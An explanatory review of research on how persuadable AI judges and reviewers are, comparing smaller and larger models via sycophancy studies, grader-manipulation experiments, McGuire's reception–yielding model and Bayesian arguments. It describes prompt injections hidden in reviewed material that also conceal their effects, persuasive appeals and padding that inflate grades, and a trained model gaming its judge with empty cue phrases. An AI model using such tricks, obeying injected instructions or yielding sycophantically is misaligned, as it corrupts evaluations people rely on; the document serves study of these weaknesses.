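# Does Lower Capability Make an AI Reviewer Harder or Easier to Persuade?

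## What does it mean to persuade an AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer is a language model that accepts, rejects or scores something, such as an essay, another model's answer, a piece of code or a user's request. Much of the technical literature calls this LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes the samples under evaluation and a context containing the instructions and criteria, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. Whoever writes the samples controls part of the input, and persuading the reviewer means using that control to change the verdict. The persuader may be a person or another model. Because the reviewer is often smaller and cheaper than the model whose work it reads, it matters whether lower capability makes a reviewer easier or harder to persuade.

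*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement in a writing experiment. In it, 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in a chat panel beside the text. The best tenth would earn a bonus that doubled their pay. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, first scored each essay on a six-point rubric. It gave many essays similar high scores, so a researcher reread the top-ranked essays and adjusted scores to separate them. This changed 6.10% of the scores, which is therefore not an error rate. The experiment studied writers' confidence and trust, and it reports no attempt to mislead the grader. But the conditions for an attempt were in place, because the bonus depended on the score, GPT-4.1 supplied fluent text, and a small model graded it first.

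People choose a grader partly on price. GPT-5 nano costs a twenty-fifth as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as full GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* page recommends the model for summarization and classification, though it now recommends GPT-5.4 nano for most new work of this kind. The saving is trivial for a single exam. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, ran 781 Estonian school essays through GPT-4.1 nine times each, once per rubric category, for about $20 in all. Cost matters when a reviewer has to read everything, as a content filter does. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, favour models under 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for a reason that has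 little to do with price per token: a school can run them on ordinary computers and keep pupils' essays in-house.

Using a weak reviewer also assumes that evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this idea as widely recognized in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, but their experiments give some reason to doubt how far it applies.

### Five routes to a wrong verdict

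A reviewer can pass a wrong solution because the solution contains a **false argument**, meaning a bad step surrounded by plausible reasoning. The flaw is in the text, so a reviewer that knows the subject well enough could find it. Experiments usually simplify this to a question with a known answer. The model answers, reads an argument for a different answer, and answers again. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models argue against each other in this way on multiple-choice exam questions.

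**Social pressure** means telling the reviewer who believes an answer or how firmly, or flattering or pleading with the reviewer, without adding information about the problem itself. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 13 kinds of social framing on 56 models, using only questions on which each model had favoured the right answer beforehand. An expert's endorsement of a wrong answer flipped the models in 55% of trials, a random person's testimonial in 46%, and a majority opinion in 21%. A user's own belief in a wrong answer flipped them in 17% of trials when the user sounded very unsure and in 47% when the user sounded very sure. Social detail that endorsed no answer, such as the user being a professor, flipped them in fewer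 than 1%.

Graders show a milder version of the same effect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, inserted seven persuasive techniques into incorrect maths solutions and had 14 models score them from 0 to 5. Appeals to reciprocity, which stress the writer's effort and ask for fair treatment in return, raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of model and test set. Appeals to pity did so in only 7. The largest rise was about 8%. This isn't directly comparable to the 55% flip rate, because a flip is a complete reversal, while a rise in the average score may come from many small increases.

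A **hidden instruction**, or prompt injection, is a command rather than an argument. The persuader places it inside the material, and the model obeys it as if it came from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested this in a public competition whose scenarios included code review, content moderation and approval workflows. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text and won by triggering a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also keeping any sign of it out of the model's final reply. A reviewer could judge code very well and still fail here, because the attack doesn't depend on how it judges the code.

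A **jailbreak** gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It belongs on the list because a model that decides whether to answer a request is reviewing that request. Jailbreaks can also use the other routes. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models refused a direct request but often complied once the attacker reworded it persuasively.

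An AI reviewer can even be persuaded by a **cue with no content**. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training one model with rewards from a second model, the judge, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The first model's answers shrank to a few words that would normally introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge kept rewarding them. In later tests, some judges accepted even a single punctuation mark.

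A single message can persuade by several routes at once. When Zhao, Li and colleagues let a persuader send its written-out reasoning along with its argument, its success rate rose from 46.3% to 65.8%. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3%, and replacing it with repetition of the conclusion gave 70.9%. A false argument that succeeds may therefore owe a good part of its success to the amount of text. The content still had some effect, since another model's reasoning on the same question, put in the same place, cut the rate to 32.4%.

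### When a reviewer should change its verdict

A good reviewer can be persuadable. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study models as legal decision-makers and say a judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so". They start from the old rule that a judge must hear both sides. A hearing is pointless if nothing in it could change the outcome, but a judge who sides with whichever advocate spoke last, or spoke best, is also a bad judge.

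The same goes for a grader that has misread a correct proof and receives a sound explanation of the misreading. Bozdag and colleagues define susceptibility as a shift away from a model's first response. They count yielding to a well-reasoned correction as a feature and yielding to manipulative framing or persistent pressure as a vulnerability, but the shift alone does not show which has happened. Training a model to resist manipulation can easily make it worse at accepting corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist got better at keeping right answers but lost the ability to accept corrections to wrong ones.

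A workable test for separating legitimate persuasion from manipulation is whether the thing that moved the verdict bears on whether the verdict is correct. Hwang and colleagues apply a version of it to maths solutions, where a fair judge should give the same score with or without the persuasive sentence. Hidden instructions and empty cues clearly fail this test. Expert endorsement is harder to classify, because a genuine endorsement is evidence, and a reviewer that cannot check an answer may do well to defer to someone who can. Deference was less justified for the models that De Marez and colleagues tested, because on the median question they kept, a model had produced the right answer in 19 of 20 free attempts before any pressure began. It is even less justified for a grader that has the full solution.

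Some disputes have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeal cases in which the human judges had split, so they could not count wrong verdicts. Instead, they measured how much a model's decision depended on the quality of the advocate arguing each side.

### How researchers count it

**Persuasion rate** is the share of cases in which a model drops its own answer for the one the persuader argued for. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right, and a persuader then argues for a particular wrong answer on each of those 160. The model switches to the persuader's answer on 40, keeps its own on 100, and gives a third answer or none on the other 20. The persuasion rate is 40 out of 160, or 25%. Zhao, Li and colleagues also report the other two shares, which they call the remain rate (here 62.5%) and the other rate (12.5%). On factual questions they count only cases where the first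 answer was right, as in this example. That is sensible, but it means that a weaker model that got only 90 questions right is tested on a different and probably easier set.

**Attack success rate** is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim or the share of targets that fall within a set number of attempts. The two can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and 25 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 20 scenarios. The rate is 5% per attempt and 40% per target. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and the rate per submission was 12.8%. Even a low rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can easily retry. At 0.5%, the lowest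 rate in the competition, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The **false positive rate** is the share of bad submissions that a reviewer accepts. A grader that passes 6 of 50 wrong solutions has a false positive rate of 12%, regardless of how it grades correct ones. In the tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, every submission had no content, so every acceptance was a false positive. Rates for some judges reached about 80%.

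A reviewer can score perfectly on that last measure by rejecting everything, so its **discrimination** also matters. Discrimination is how well a reviewer separates good submissions from bad, not how often it accepts submissions. A grader that passes 45 of 50 right solutions and 6 of 50 wrong ones discriminates well. A grader that rejects all 100 does not discriminate at all, even though no persuader can get a wrong solution past it.

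AI graders can be too lenient or too harsh. On the Estonian final-year essays, GPT-4.1 scored 4.68 points above the human average of 13.92 on a 27-point scale, and a sterner prompt barely changed that. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026), a short instruction to grade strictly made models too harsh. It threw off 14 of 17 open-weights models (which anyone can download and run) by an average of 8 or more points out of 35, and three stopped grading altogether. Anyone who counted only the bad work that got through would mistake this harshness for resistance to persuasion.

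### What "lower capability" can mean

A model can be less capable than another in at least four senses. It may have fewer parameters, or score lower on benchmarks (standard tests), or give its answer without writing out intermediate reasoning first, or belong to an older generation. These do not always go together. OpenAI's own launch figures for GPT-5 nano and the older GPT-4.1, the grader and the writing assistant in the essay experiment, make the point:

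| Benchmark | GPT-5 nano (high reasoning) | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME '25 (competition maths) | 85.2% | 46.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 54.7% | 54.6% |
| Aider polyglot (code editing) | 48.4% | 52.9% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service with tools) | 62.3% | 74.0% |

GPT-5 nano is the cheap model of its generation, but it reasons before answering and GPT-4.1 does not. Whether the essays had a weaker or a stronger grader depends on which row of the table most resembles essay grading, and none is especially close. For a reviewer, reasoning before answering may matter more than price. OpenAI found that GPT-4o, the default grader on one instruction-following test, often mis-scored answers, and that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was significantly more accurate on the samples its staff inspected.

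Parameter count is a cleaner measure, but only where developers publish it. Outsiders have to guess the size of closed models. Favero and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.1 has at least a hundred times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model, but that is only a minimum, and the actual number could be much higher.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because each company trains its models differently, including against attacks. In the prompt injection competition, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That gap cannot be attributed to a difference in capability, because the models' training differed and the organizers had turned reasoning off for most models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability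 and robustness across the 13 models, but these differences in training and reasoning settings affect that correlation too.

Better designs hold more of this fixed. De Marez and colleagues compare models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters within six families, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Zhao, Li and colleagues include three models whose reasoning they can switch on and off without changing the parameters.

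## Why could lower capability work either way?

A less capable reviewer is worse at spotting the flaw in a bad argument, so it ought to be easier to fool. But it may also fail to follow the argument, which would make the argument less likely to persuade it. The American social psychologist William McGuire combined these two effects in one account in 1968. He was writing about people, but the same reasoning applies to any reader.

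### Reception and yielding

McGuire split persuasion into two stages. **Reception** means attending to a message and understanding it. **Yielding** means accepting the message once it has been understood. The chance that a message influences someone is then a product:

chance of influence = chance of reception × chance of yielding after reception

Ability raises the first factor because an able reader understands more of a difficult message. It lowers the second because that reader also notices more of the message's faults and knows more that contradicts it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three imaginary reviewers.

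| Reviewer | Reception of a difficult argument | Yielding | Influence of the difficult argument | Influence of a one-line cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Suppose the difficult argument is a long proof with one subtle false step. The weak reviewer would accept almost anything it understood, but it rarely understands the proof. The strong reviewer nearly always understands it and usually finds the false step. The middling reviewer understands the proof well enough to find it convincing but not well enough to find the false step, so the proof persuades it more than twice as often as either of the others. Influence therefore rises with ability at first and then falls.

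The last column covers a message that anyone can take in, such as one sentence saying that an expert endorses the answer. Reception is then 1 for all three reviewers, so persuasion depends only on yielding, and the hump becomes a steady decline from 0.90 to 0.20.

Extra ability makes a reviewer easier to persuade if reception rises by a larger factor than yielding falls, and harder to persuade if yielding falls by the larger factor. From the weak reviewer to the middling one, reception triples while yielding falls by less than a quarter, so influence goes up. From the middling reviewer to the strong one, reception rises by about 58% while yielding falls by about 71%, so influence goes down. With a much harder argument, the strongest reviewer could be the easiest to persuade. For example, if reception were 0.02, 0.15 and 0.7, with yielding unchanged, the three products would be 0.018, 0.105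 and 0.14.

The same reviewers can therefore produce a rise, a hump or a decline, depending only on how hard the message is to understand. This helps the model explain why experiments disagree, but it also makes the model hard to refute, because almost any curve fits if a researcher may choose the reception figures afterwards. A proper test has to measure understanding separately from the verdict, because reviewers can have similar rates for opposite reasons, as the weak and strong reviewers in the table do (0.18 and 0.19).

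### What happened when psychologists tested it

Rhodes and Wood (1992), in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, pooled earlier persuasion experiments to check McGuire's predictions. They found the hump for self-esteem but not for intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, while people of lower intelligence were easier to influence than people of higher intelligence.

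So the evidence closest to capability supports a decline, not a hump. McGuire's model can accommodate this if nearly everyone could understand most of the messages, or if the experiments included few people who would have struggled to understand them. In the table, for example, the two reviewers other than the weak one show a decline, from 0.42 to 0.19, even for the difficult argument. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence for a hump in intelligence. This meta-analysis alone suggests that less able people are easier to persuade with typical messages.

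Early work on language models leans the same way. Suttle and Lillis cite research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. In some model families, however, persuadability does appear to peak at intermediate capability, and models cover a wider range of ability than the people in a typical psychology experiment. The smallest models may have trouble understanding the question, let alone the argument about it.

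### Persuasion without understanding

Under McGuire's formula, a reviewer that misses an argument has no chance of being persuaded by it. Chaiken (1980) questioned the underlying assumption, made in much earlier research, that the source, the message and the audience matter only through their effect on reception or yielding. Chaiken distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as trusting experts. Someone using such a rule can accept a conclusion without taking in the arguments for it.

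People who know little about a subject have more reason to use such rules. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, reasoned that people who can recall few relevant beliefs or experiences find it hard to analyse a message critically. They therefore expected these people to judge it by surface features, such as its length. Length mattered little to people who could recall more. Similarly, meaningless padding raised a persuader's success rate in the experiment by Zhao, Li and colleagues, but we can't tell from that result alone whether padding works better on weaker models.

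The formula needs only one more term to include this route. Let C be the chance that a reviewer which has not understood the argument accepts the conclusion anyway, because the text is long or sounds authoritative. Then:

chance of influence = reception × yielding + (1 − reception) × C

When C is 0, this is McGuire's original model. When C is 0.3, the difficult argument influences the weak reviewer 42% of the time, the middling one 54% and the strong one about 21%. When C is 0.6, it influences the weak and middling reviewers equally often, 66% of the time. Above 0.6, the weak reviewer is the easiest to persuade, even though it understands the argument only one time in five. The middling reviewer is the easiest to persuade only if reviewers who don't understand an argument are usually unmoved by it. That assumption is doubtful for a grader facing a confident, well-formatted solution.

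Ability is also different from the inclination to use it. *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, by Briñol and Petty, reviews research on "need for cognition", a person's tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thought. People with a high need for cognition tend to form attitudes by analysing the quality of the information in a message. In the elaboration likelihood model, which the chapter uses, people range from giving a message almost no thought to examining it extensively. Those who want an accurate answer but are too distracted to work one out tend to look for signs of accuracy, such as a credible source. A capable reviewer that answers immediately, without working through the material, might therefore behave like a weak one.

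More thought is not always protective, though. Briñol and Petty separate the amount of thinking from its direction, since people can think of reasons to reject a message or to accept it. A strong reviewer that sets out to defend its first verdict will be good at finding objections to sound corrections as well as to false arguments. If it rarely yields, that would then reflect stubbornness as much as judgment.

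### Could weaker thinking make a mind more stubborn?

All of these accounts allow a weak reader to be gullible at least some of the time. By contrast, in *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an essay in the magazine Reason, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier rejects the idea of an arms race in which liars develop better tricks and listeners better defences. On that view, someone whose defences fail will believe anything, much as a computer with outdated security software is open to attack.

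Mercier compares human communication to diet instead. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, so it has little need to judge unfamiliar food. Rats and humans try almost anything that looks edible, so they need to be more careful. Mercier thinks openness to messages and vigilance about them evolved together in the same way. Our ancestors responded to a narrow set of signals, and newer mental machinery made people both more receptive to messages and better at checking them. If something disrupts that machinery, people should fall back to the older, more conservative state and become harder to influence.

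Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues appear to contradict this. They showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and told them a moment later whether each one was true or false. Sometimes participants had to press a button when they heard a tone, which interrupted their thinking. Interrupted participants were more likely to remember statements as true, whatever they had been told. Gilbert's group concluded that people accept a statement at first and need effort to reject it.

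Mercier replies that the result depends on the statements. Few people know anything about Hopi words, and learning that a ghoren is not a jug is of little use to them. People initially reject "soft soap is edible" because it conflicts with what they already know. They also initially doubt statements like "John is a liberal", which would tell them something useful if false. This is a good reason not to generalize from the Hopi experiment. It also suggests that how easily listeners are persuaded may depend mainly on whether they have relevant knowledge, which weak reviewers often lack.

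Mercier's other evidence is less convincing here. Of about 4,400 American soldiers held captive in the Korean War, 23 went to China afterwards, and Mercier doubts that any of them was a real convert. Brainwashing therefore had very little success. But the captors were enemies whom the prisoners had no reason to trust, and nobody compared exhausted prisoners with rested ones who had heard the same message. The episode shows that exhaustion does not make people believe whatever they are told, which is weaker than showing that it makes them more stubborn.

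### The case for refusing to follow

A limited reasoner might also resist persuasion on purpose. The best-known case for doing so is *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander describes finding the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky's argument obviously right, then finding a rebuttal obviously right, and then being won over again by the reply. Other cranks were just as convincing, and their theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as good to you as true ones, how good an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, and you should keep your earlier view or accept that of the relevant experts.

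This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. How far a reviewer should move toward another answer depends on how much more often it finds the case for that answer convincing when the answer is right than when it is wrong. A reviewer that is 80% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question has odds of 4 to 1. If it finds the opposing case convincing 60% of the time whether or not that case is right, the ratio is 1 and it should stay at 80%. An expert might find the opposing case convincing 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, which is a ratio of 9. The odds then become 4 to 9, so the expert's confidence should drop to about 31% and it should change its answer.

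The philosopher Jeremy Fantl reaches a similar conclusion in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. Amateurs are bad at finding flaws, so they should expect to meet arguments that look flawless to them. Because meeting one is unsurprising, it is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Amateurs can therefore dismiss an argument because it is too sophisticated for them, which can leave them in a better position than experts, who can't dismiss it for that reason.

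The amateur dismisses true arguments as well as false ones. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which the reviewer starts with 80 right answers, and a persuader who argues for the opposite answer every time. An amateur that refuses to listen finishes with 80 right. If it instead follows every argument it finds convincing, and is convinced by 60% of true and false arguments alike, it loses 48 right answers and corrects 12 wrong ones, finishing with 44. Refusal is better for the amateur, though it leaves all 20 original mistakes uncorrected, however good the arguments against them. An expert that also starts with 80 right, but is convinced by 90% of true arguments and 10% of false ones, loses 8 and corrects 18. It finishes with 90, which is 10 more than if it had refused to listen.

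The policy also works only if the reviewer's first answer is somewhat reliable. An amateur's sense that something is obviously true may be no more reliable than their grasp of the counterargument. The reviewer also has to know it is an amateur. A weak reviewer that overestimates its ability will follow arguments it should have ignored, while a strong one that underestimates its ability will ignore arguments it could have checked.

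I'd also expect the policy to suit some reviewing jobs much better than others.

A grader with a reference solution has independent grounds for its verdict, so it can safely ignore a clever defence of a different answer. A grader reading a new proof has no such grounds, because it must judge the argument itself. If it refuses to be persuaded by arguments it cannot check, it will reject every proof beyond its level, including the sound ones.

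### Where models may differ from people

A language model processes all the text it receives, so it fails at reception only when it doesn't understand the message, whereas people also miss parts because they are bored or distracted. Even quite weak models should understand short, simple messages. Persuadability is therefore more likely to decline steadily as capability rises for social pressure and empty cues, and to peak at intermediate capability for arguments that are hard to understand.

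Yielding may differ even more between people and models. Briñol and Petty group the motives behind attitude change into four: knowledge, consistency, self-worth and social approval. A person may hold on to an opinion to protect their self-esteem, but there is no good reason to assume a model does. A model's tendency to yield depends heavily on its training, and developers can change it without making the model any better at the subject, as with the models trained only to resist persuasion. Two models with equal understanding can therefore differ greatly in how readily they yield.

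Hidden instructions could even reverse the usual direction. People don't normally feel bound to obey a stranger's command just because they understand it, but developers train models to follow instructions. A more capable model may be better at noticing and carrying out an instruction buried in a long document. Unless its training also teaches it which instructions to ignore, both reception and yielding could rise with capability.

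Mercier's argument applies least well to language models because it rests on evolutionary history. A small language model has no older, more cautious core to fall back on when it fails to understand something, so whether it is stubborn or compliant depends on how its developers built and trained it.

### What each account predicts

McGuire's model predicts that reviewers of intermediate capability are the easiest to persuade with a difficult argument, and that the harder the argument, the more capable the most easily persuaded reviewers will be. For simple arguments, it predicts that reviewers become harder to persuade as their capability increases. It also predicts that a weak reviewer who is not persuaded by a difficult argument will usually be unable to explain it. Simplifying the argument without improving its logic should make that reviewer more likely to be persuaded.

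If weak reviewers rely on Chaiken's simple rules, they should be persuaded even by arguments they cannot explain. Replacing the reasoning with padding of the same length should make little difference to them but a large difference to strong reviewers. Changing the stated source should make a large difference to weak reviewers and little to strong ones.

Mercier's account is based on evolution, but if it applies to models, it predicts that weaker reviewers will be harder to persuade in general, even with short messages they clearly understand. It also predicts that they will reject true corrections about as often as false ones.

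A reviewer that deliberately refuses to be persuaded, as Alexander recommends, would also resist true and false arguments alike, but only in subjects where it cannot tell them apart. It might summarize an argument correctly, find nothing wrong with it, and keep its verdict anyway. It should still change its verdict when given evidence it can check, such as a calculation short enough to redo.

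## Do smaller models give way more easily to false arguments?

On questions with a right answer, smaller models usually give way more easily, at least when someone simply tells them that a wrong answer is right. It is less certain that they also give way more easily to a worked-out false argument, because few experiments vary only the size of the model. De Marez and colleagues provide the most careful size comparison. For each changed answer, they separate how firmly the model favoured the truth to begin with from how far the pressure moved it.

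### Margin and push

De Marez and colleagues took their questions from PlausibleQA, a dataset that pairs each right answer with several believable wrong ones. A model saw the right answer beside one wrong answer, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each. They define its preference for the truth as:

S = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

S is positive when the model favours the right answer, zero when it is indifferent and negative when it favours the wrong one. They averaged S over both orders of the two options, so that a habit of choosing the first option could not pass for knowledge. The value without any pressure, S₀, is the **truth margin**. If S_t is the value under pressure of type t, the shift caused by the pressure is:

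ΔS_t = S_t − S₀

An answer flips when S₀ is above zero and S_t is below zero. This happens only if the push toward the wrong answer, −ΔS_t, is larger than the margin, S₀. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary models.

| Model | P(right) before | S₀ | ΔS_t | S_t | P(right) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.2 | −3.0 | −0.8 | 31% |
| B | 99% | 4.6 | −3.0 | 1.6 | 83% |
| C | 90% | 2.2 | −1.5 | 0.7 | 67% |

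Only A flips. B feels the same push but started out surer, while C was no surer than A but the pressure moved it half as far. The difference between any two models after pressure is the sum of these two effects:

S_t(B) − S_t(A) = [S₀(B) − S₀(A)] + [ΔS_t(B) − ΔS_t(A)]

B's advantage over A is 2.4, all from the first bracket, while C's is 1.5, all from the second. A test that reported only flips would give B and C the same score, even though B would flip more easily on any question it knew less well.

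Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, give a real example from a model that writes out its reasoning. A simulated user asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested a wrong answer, tidal waves and sedimentation. Earlier, the user had mentioned that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. The log ratio of right to wrong stood at +5.4 partway through the reasoning. It fell to −2.4 at the fifth sentence, which used the fate of the village as a reason to agree with the user. That is a push of 7.8 against a margin of 5.4. (The 5.4 is not strictly S₀, because the user's suggestion was in the prompt from the start.)

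### Tuning helps large models more than small ones

The 56 models included 23 pairs, each made up of a base model (the raw text predictor) and its instruction-tuned version (the assistant). De Marez and colleagues scored each model by its flip rate under whichever manipulation worked best on it.

In 17 of the 23 pairs, the tuned version was more robust. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Where tuning hurt a model below 7 billion parameters, the worst-case flip rate typically rose by about 42 percentage points, whereas the typical improvement in that size range was about 9 points. Above 7 billion, tuning helped fairly consistently.

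The next table compares the smallest and largest models within each family and shows where this reversal comes from. Positive numbers mean more protection for the right answer.

| Smallest to largest in a family | Median change in truth margin | Median change in response to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | +2.88 | −0.85 |
| Instruction-tuned models | +7.68 | +1.44 |

Larger base models favour the truth by a wider margin, but pressure also tends to move them slightly further. Among tuned models, the margin grows much faster with size, and larger models move less under pressure. At 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning widens the margin only modestly and makes the model more responsive to pressure. A very small assistant is therefore more likely to go along with its user after tuning, because its preference for the truth hasn't strengthened enough to compensate. In a simulation where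 base and tuned models had the same average margin and the same average response to pressure, the interaction between size and tuning shrank by about 80%.

Across all sizes, tuning cut the flip rate on identical items from 23.3% to 16.3%, and nearly all of that drop came from larger margins. The median gain in margin was 10.75, but this overstates the change because tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general, and their margins are 3.9 times as spread out. Measured against each model's own spread, the margin gain was 1.10 and the gain in resistance to pressure was 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tuning may therefore offer little protection on questions where a model's margin is small. With bribery, for instance, tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up but gave up 301 that the base models had kept, even though the typical answer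 had become much safer.

Tuned models matter most here because almost all AI reviewers are tuned. Larger tuned models flipped less often, both on questions where they began nearly undecided and on questions where they began very sure. Larger base models also favored the true answer more strongly after pressure on 81% of the items compared, but their flip rate barely changed with size.

This is good evidence about size, with some gaps. The paired comparison of base and tuned models has 28,704 observations but only 87 different questions, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. The manipulations also contain only endorsements or a bribe, so the experiment shows that small models give way more easily to endorsement but doesn't test how they respond to reasons.

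### Resistance or stubbornness?

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same trend with more questions and larger models. They gave 42,608 factual questions to 14 tuned models, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's largest open models. Each model answered first without a user's opinion, then with a correct opinion, and then with a wrong one. When the opinion was wrong, every model got some questions wrong that it had first answered correctly, 19.5% of them on average. Larger models made fewer of these errors, but most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and it then levelled off.

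The comparison may even understate the advantage of size. It counts only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, and a larger model answers more of the hard ones correctly, so it is tested on a harder set. Models give way most on hard questions. In geography, for example, the average loss was 43% on the hardest questions and 11% on the easiest.

These figures measure how well models resist persuasion, not how well they tell true claims from false ones. The same is true of the results in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026), which showed 18 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters only false statements about well-known facts. A model counted as persuaded only if it then denied the true fact and affirmed the false one. Bigger models gave way less often.

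The experiment by Seo and colleagues included right opinions as well as wrong ones, which helps to show whether larger models are also better at telling them apart. In most families, larger models were more likely to adopt a right opinion after getting the question wrong alone, though the Mistral models were the main exception. Larger models were also less likely to drop a right answer when the user agreed with it, an odd mistake that models made about 4.5% of the time. Greater size therefore seems to help models distinguish right opinions from wrong ones, not just resist persuasion. It did not help them correct themselves when both they and the user were wrong.

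*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that interventions against sycophancy could make models less responsive to context in general. Adding parameters doesn't appear to have that effect, at least in most of the model families that Seo and colleagues tested.

Size still doesn't reliably predict how easily models from different families are persuaded. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the widest gap between right and wrong opinions in that experiment, which suggests that users sway them more than other models. Du and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 followed false statements more than Llama 3 did.

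The steepest size trend comes from *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which tested small vision-language models (which read images as well as text) as scorers of fantasy characters. Smaller models were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of parameter count. But the p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of only six models, and a related measure of inflated scoring showed a weaker trend that was not statistically significant.

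### When the persuader gives reasons

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, used full arguments. Nine models took turns as persuader and listener, each playing one of 18 invented people, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher. The persuader wrote a paragraph for or against a statement from a collection of propaganda. Before and after reading it, the listener answered five questions about whether the statement was true. Roy then measured the distance between the two sets of answers, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

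JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the answers stay the same and rises as they move apart. Listeners' average scores ranged from about 0.04 for the model least easily moved to 0.25 for the most easily moved.

Four of the nine models were Qwen 1.5 models, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Roy reports that when these four argued among themselves, the 7B model changed its views most and the 14B model hardly at all. Roy suggests that the 7B model could follow a complex argument but lacked the settled views to resist it. This fits the reception and yielding model, which predicts that difficult messages are most persuasive to those of intermediate ability.

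The thesis's appendix supports only the rising half of the hump. Its figures for the five persuaders from outside the Qwen family average 0.04 for the 1.8B listener, 0.13 for the 4B, 0.18 for the 7B and 0.17 for the 14B, so the largest Qwen model moved about as much as the 7B. The near-zero results come from only two pairings, in which the 14B model listened to the 1.8B model (about 0.001) or to another copy of itself (about 0.006). The appendix lists shifts of about 0.10 and 0.14 when the 14B model listened to the 4B and 7B models, which contradicts the claim that it stayed near zero whatever the size of the persuader. But those two figures are doubtful. They match the results for the same pairs with the roles swapped, to six decimal places, and this match is almost certainly an error.

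The thesis is weak evidence that the most capable model resists persuasion best, and somewhat better evidence that the least capable one barely changes its view. Even the better evidence comes from one old model family. Alibaba has since released Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, both of which De Marez and colleagues tested. The listeners were also playing characters, so part of a shift may reflect how a model portrays a fisherman, for example. The measure ignores truth and direction, so a model talked out of a false belief scores the same as one talked into it. Models of similar size also differed greatly. Two with 8 billion parameters, a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.1, averaged about 0.04 and 0.07, far below the Qwen 7B.

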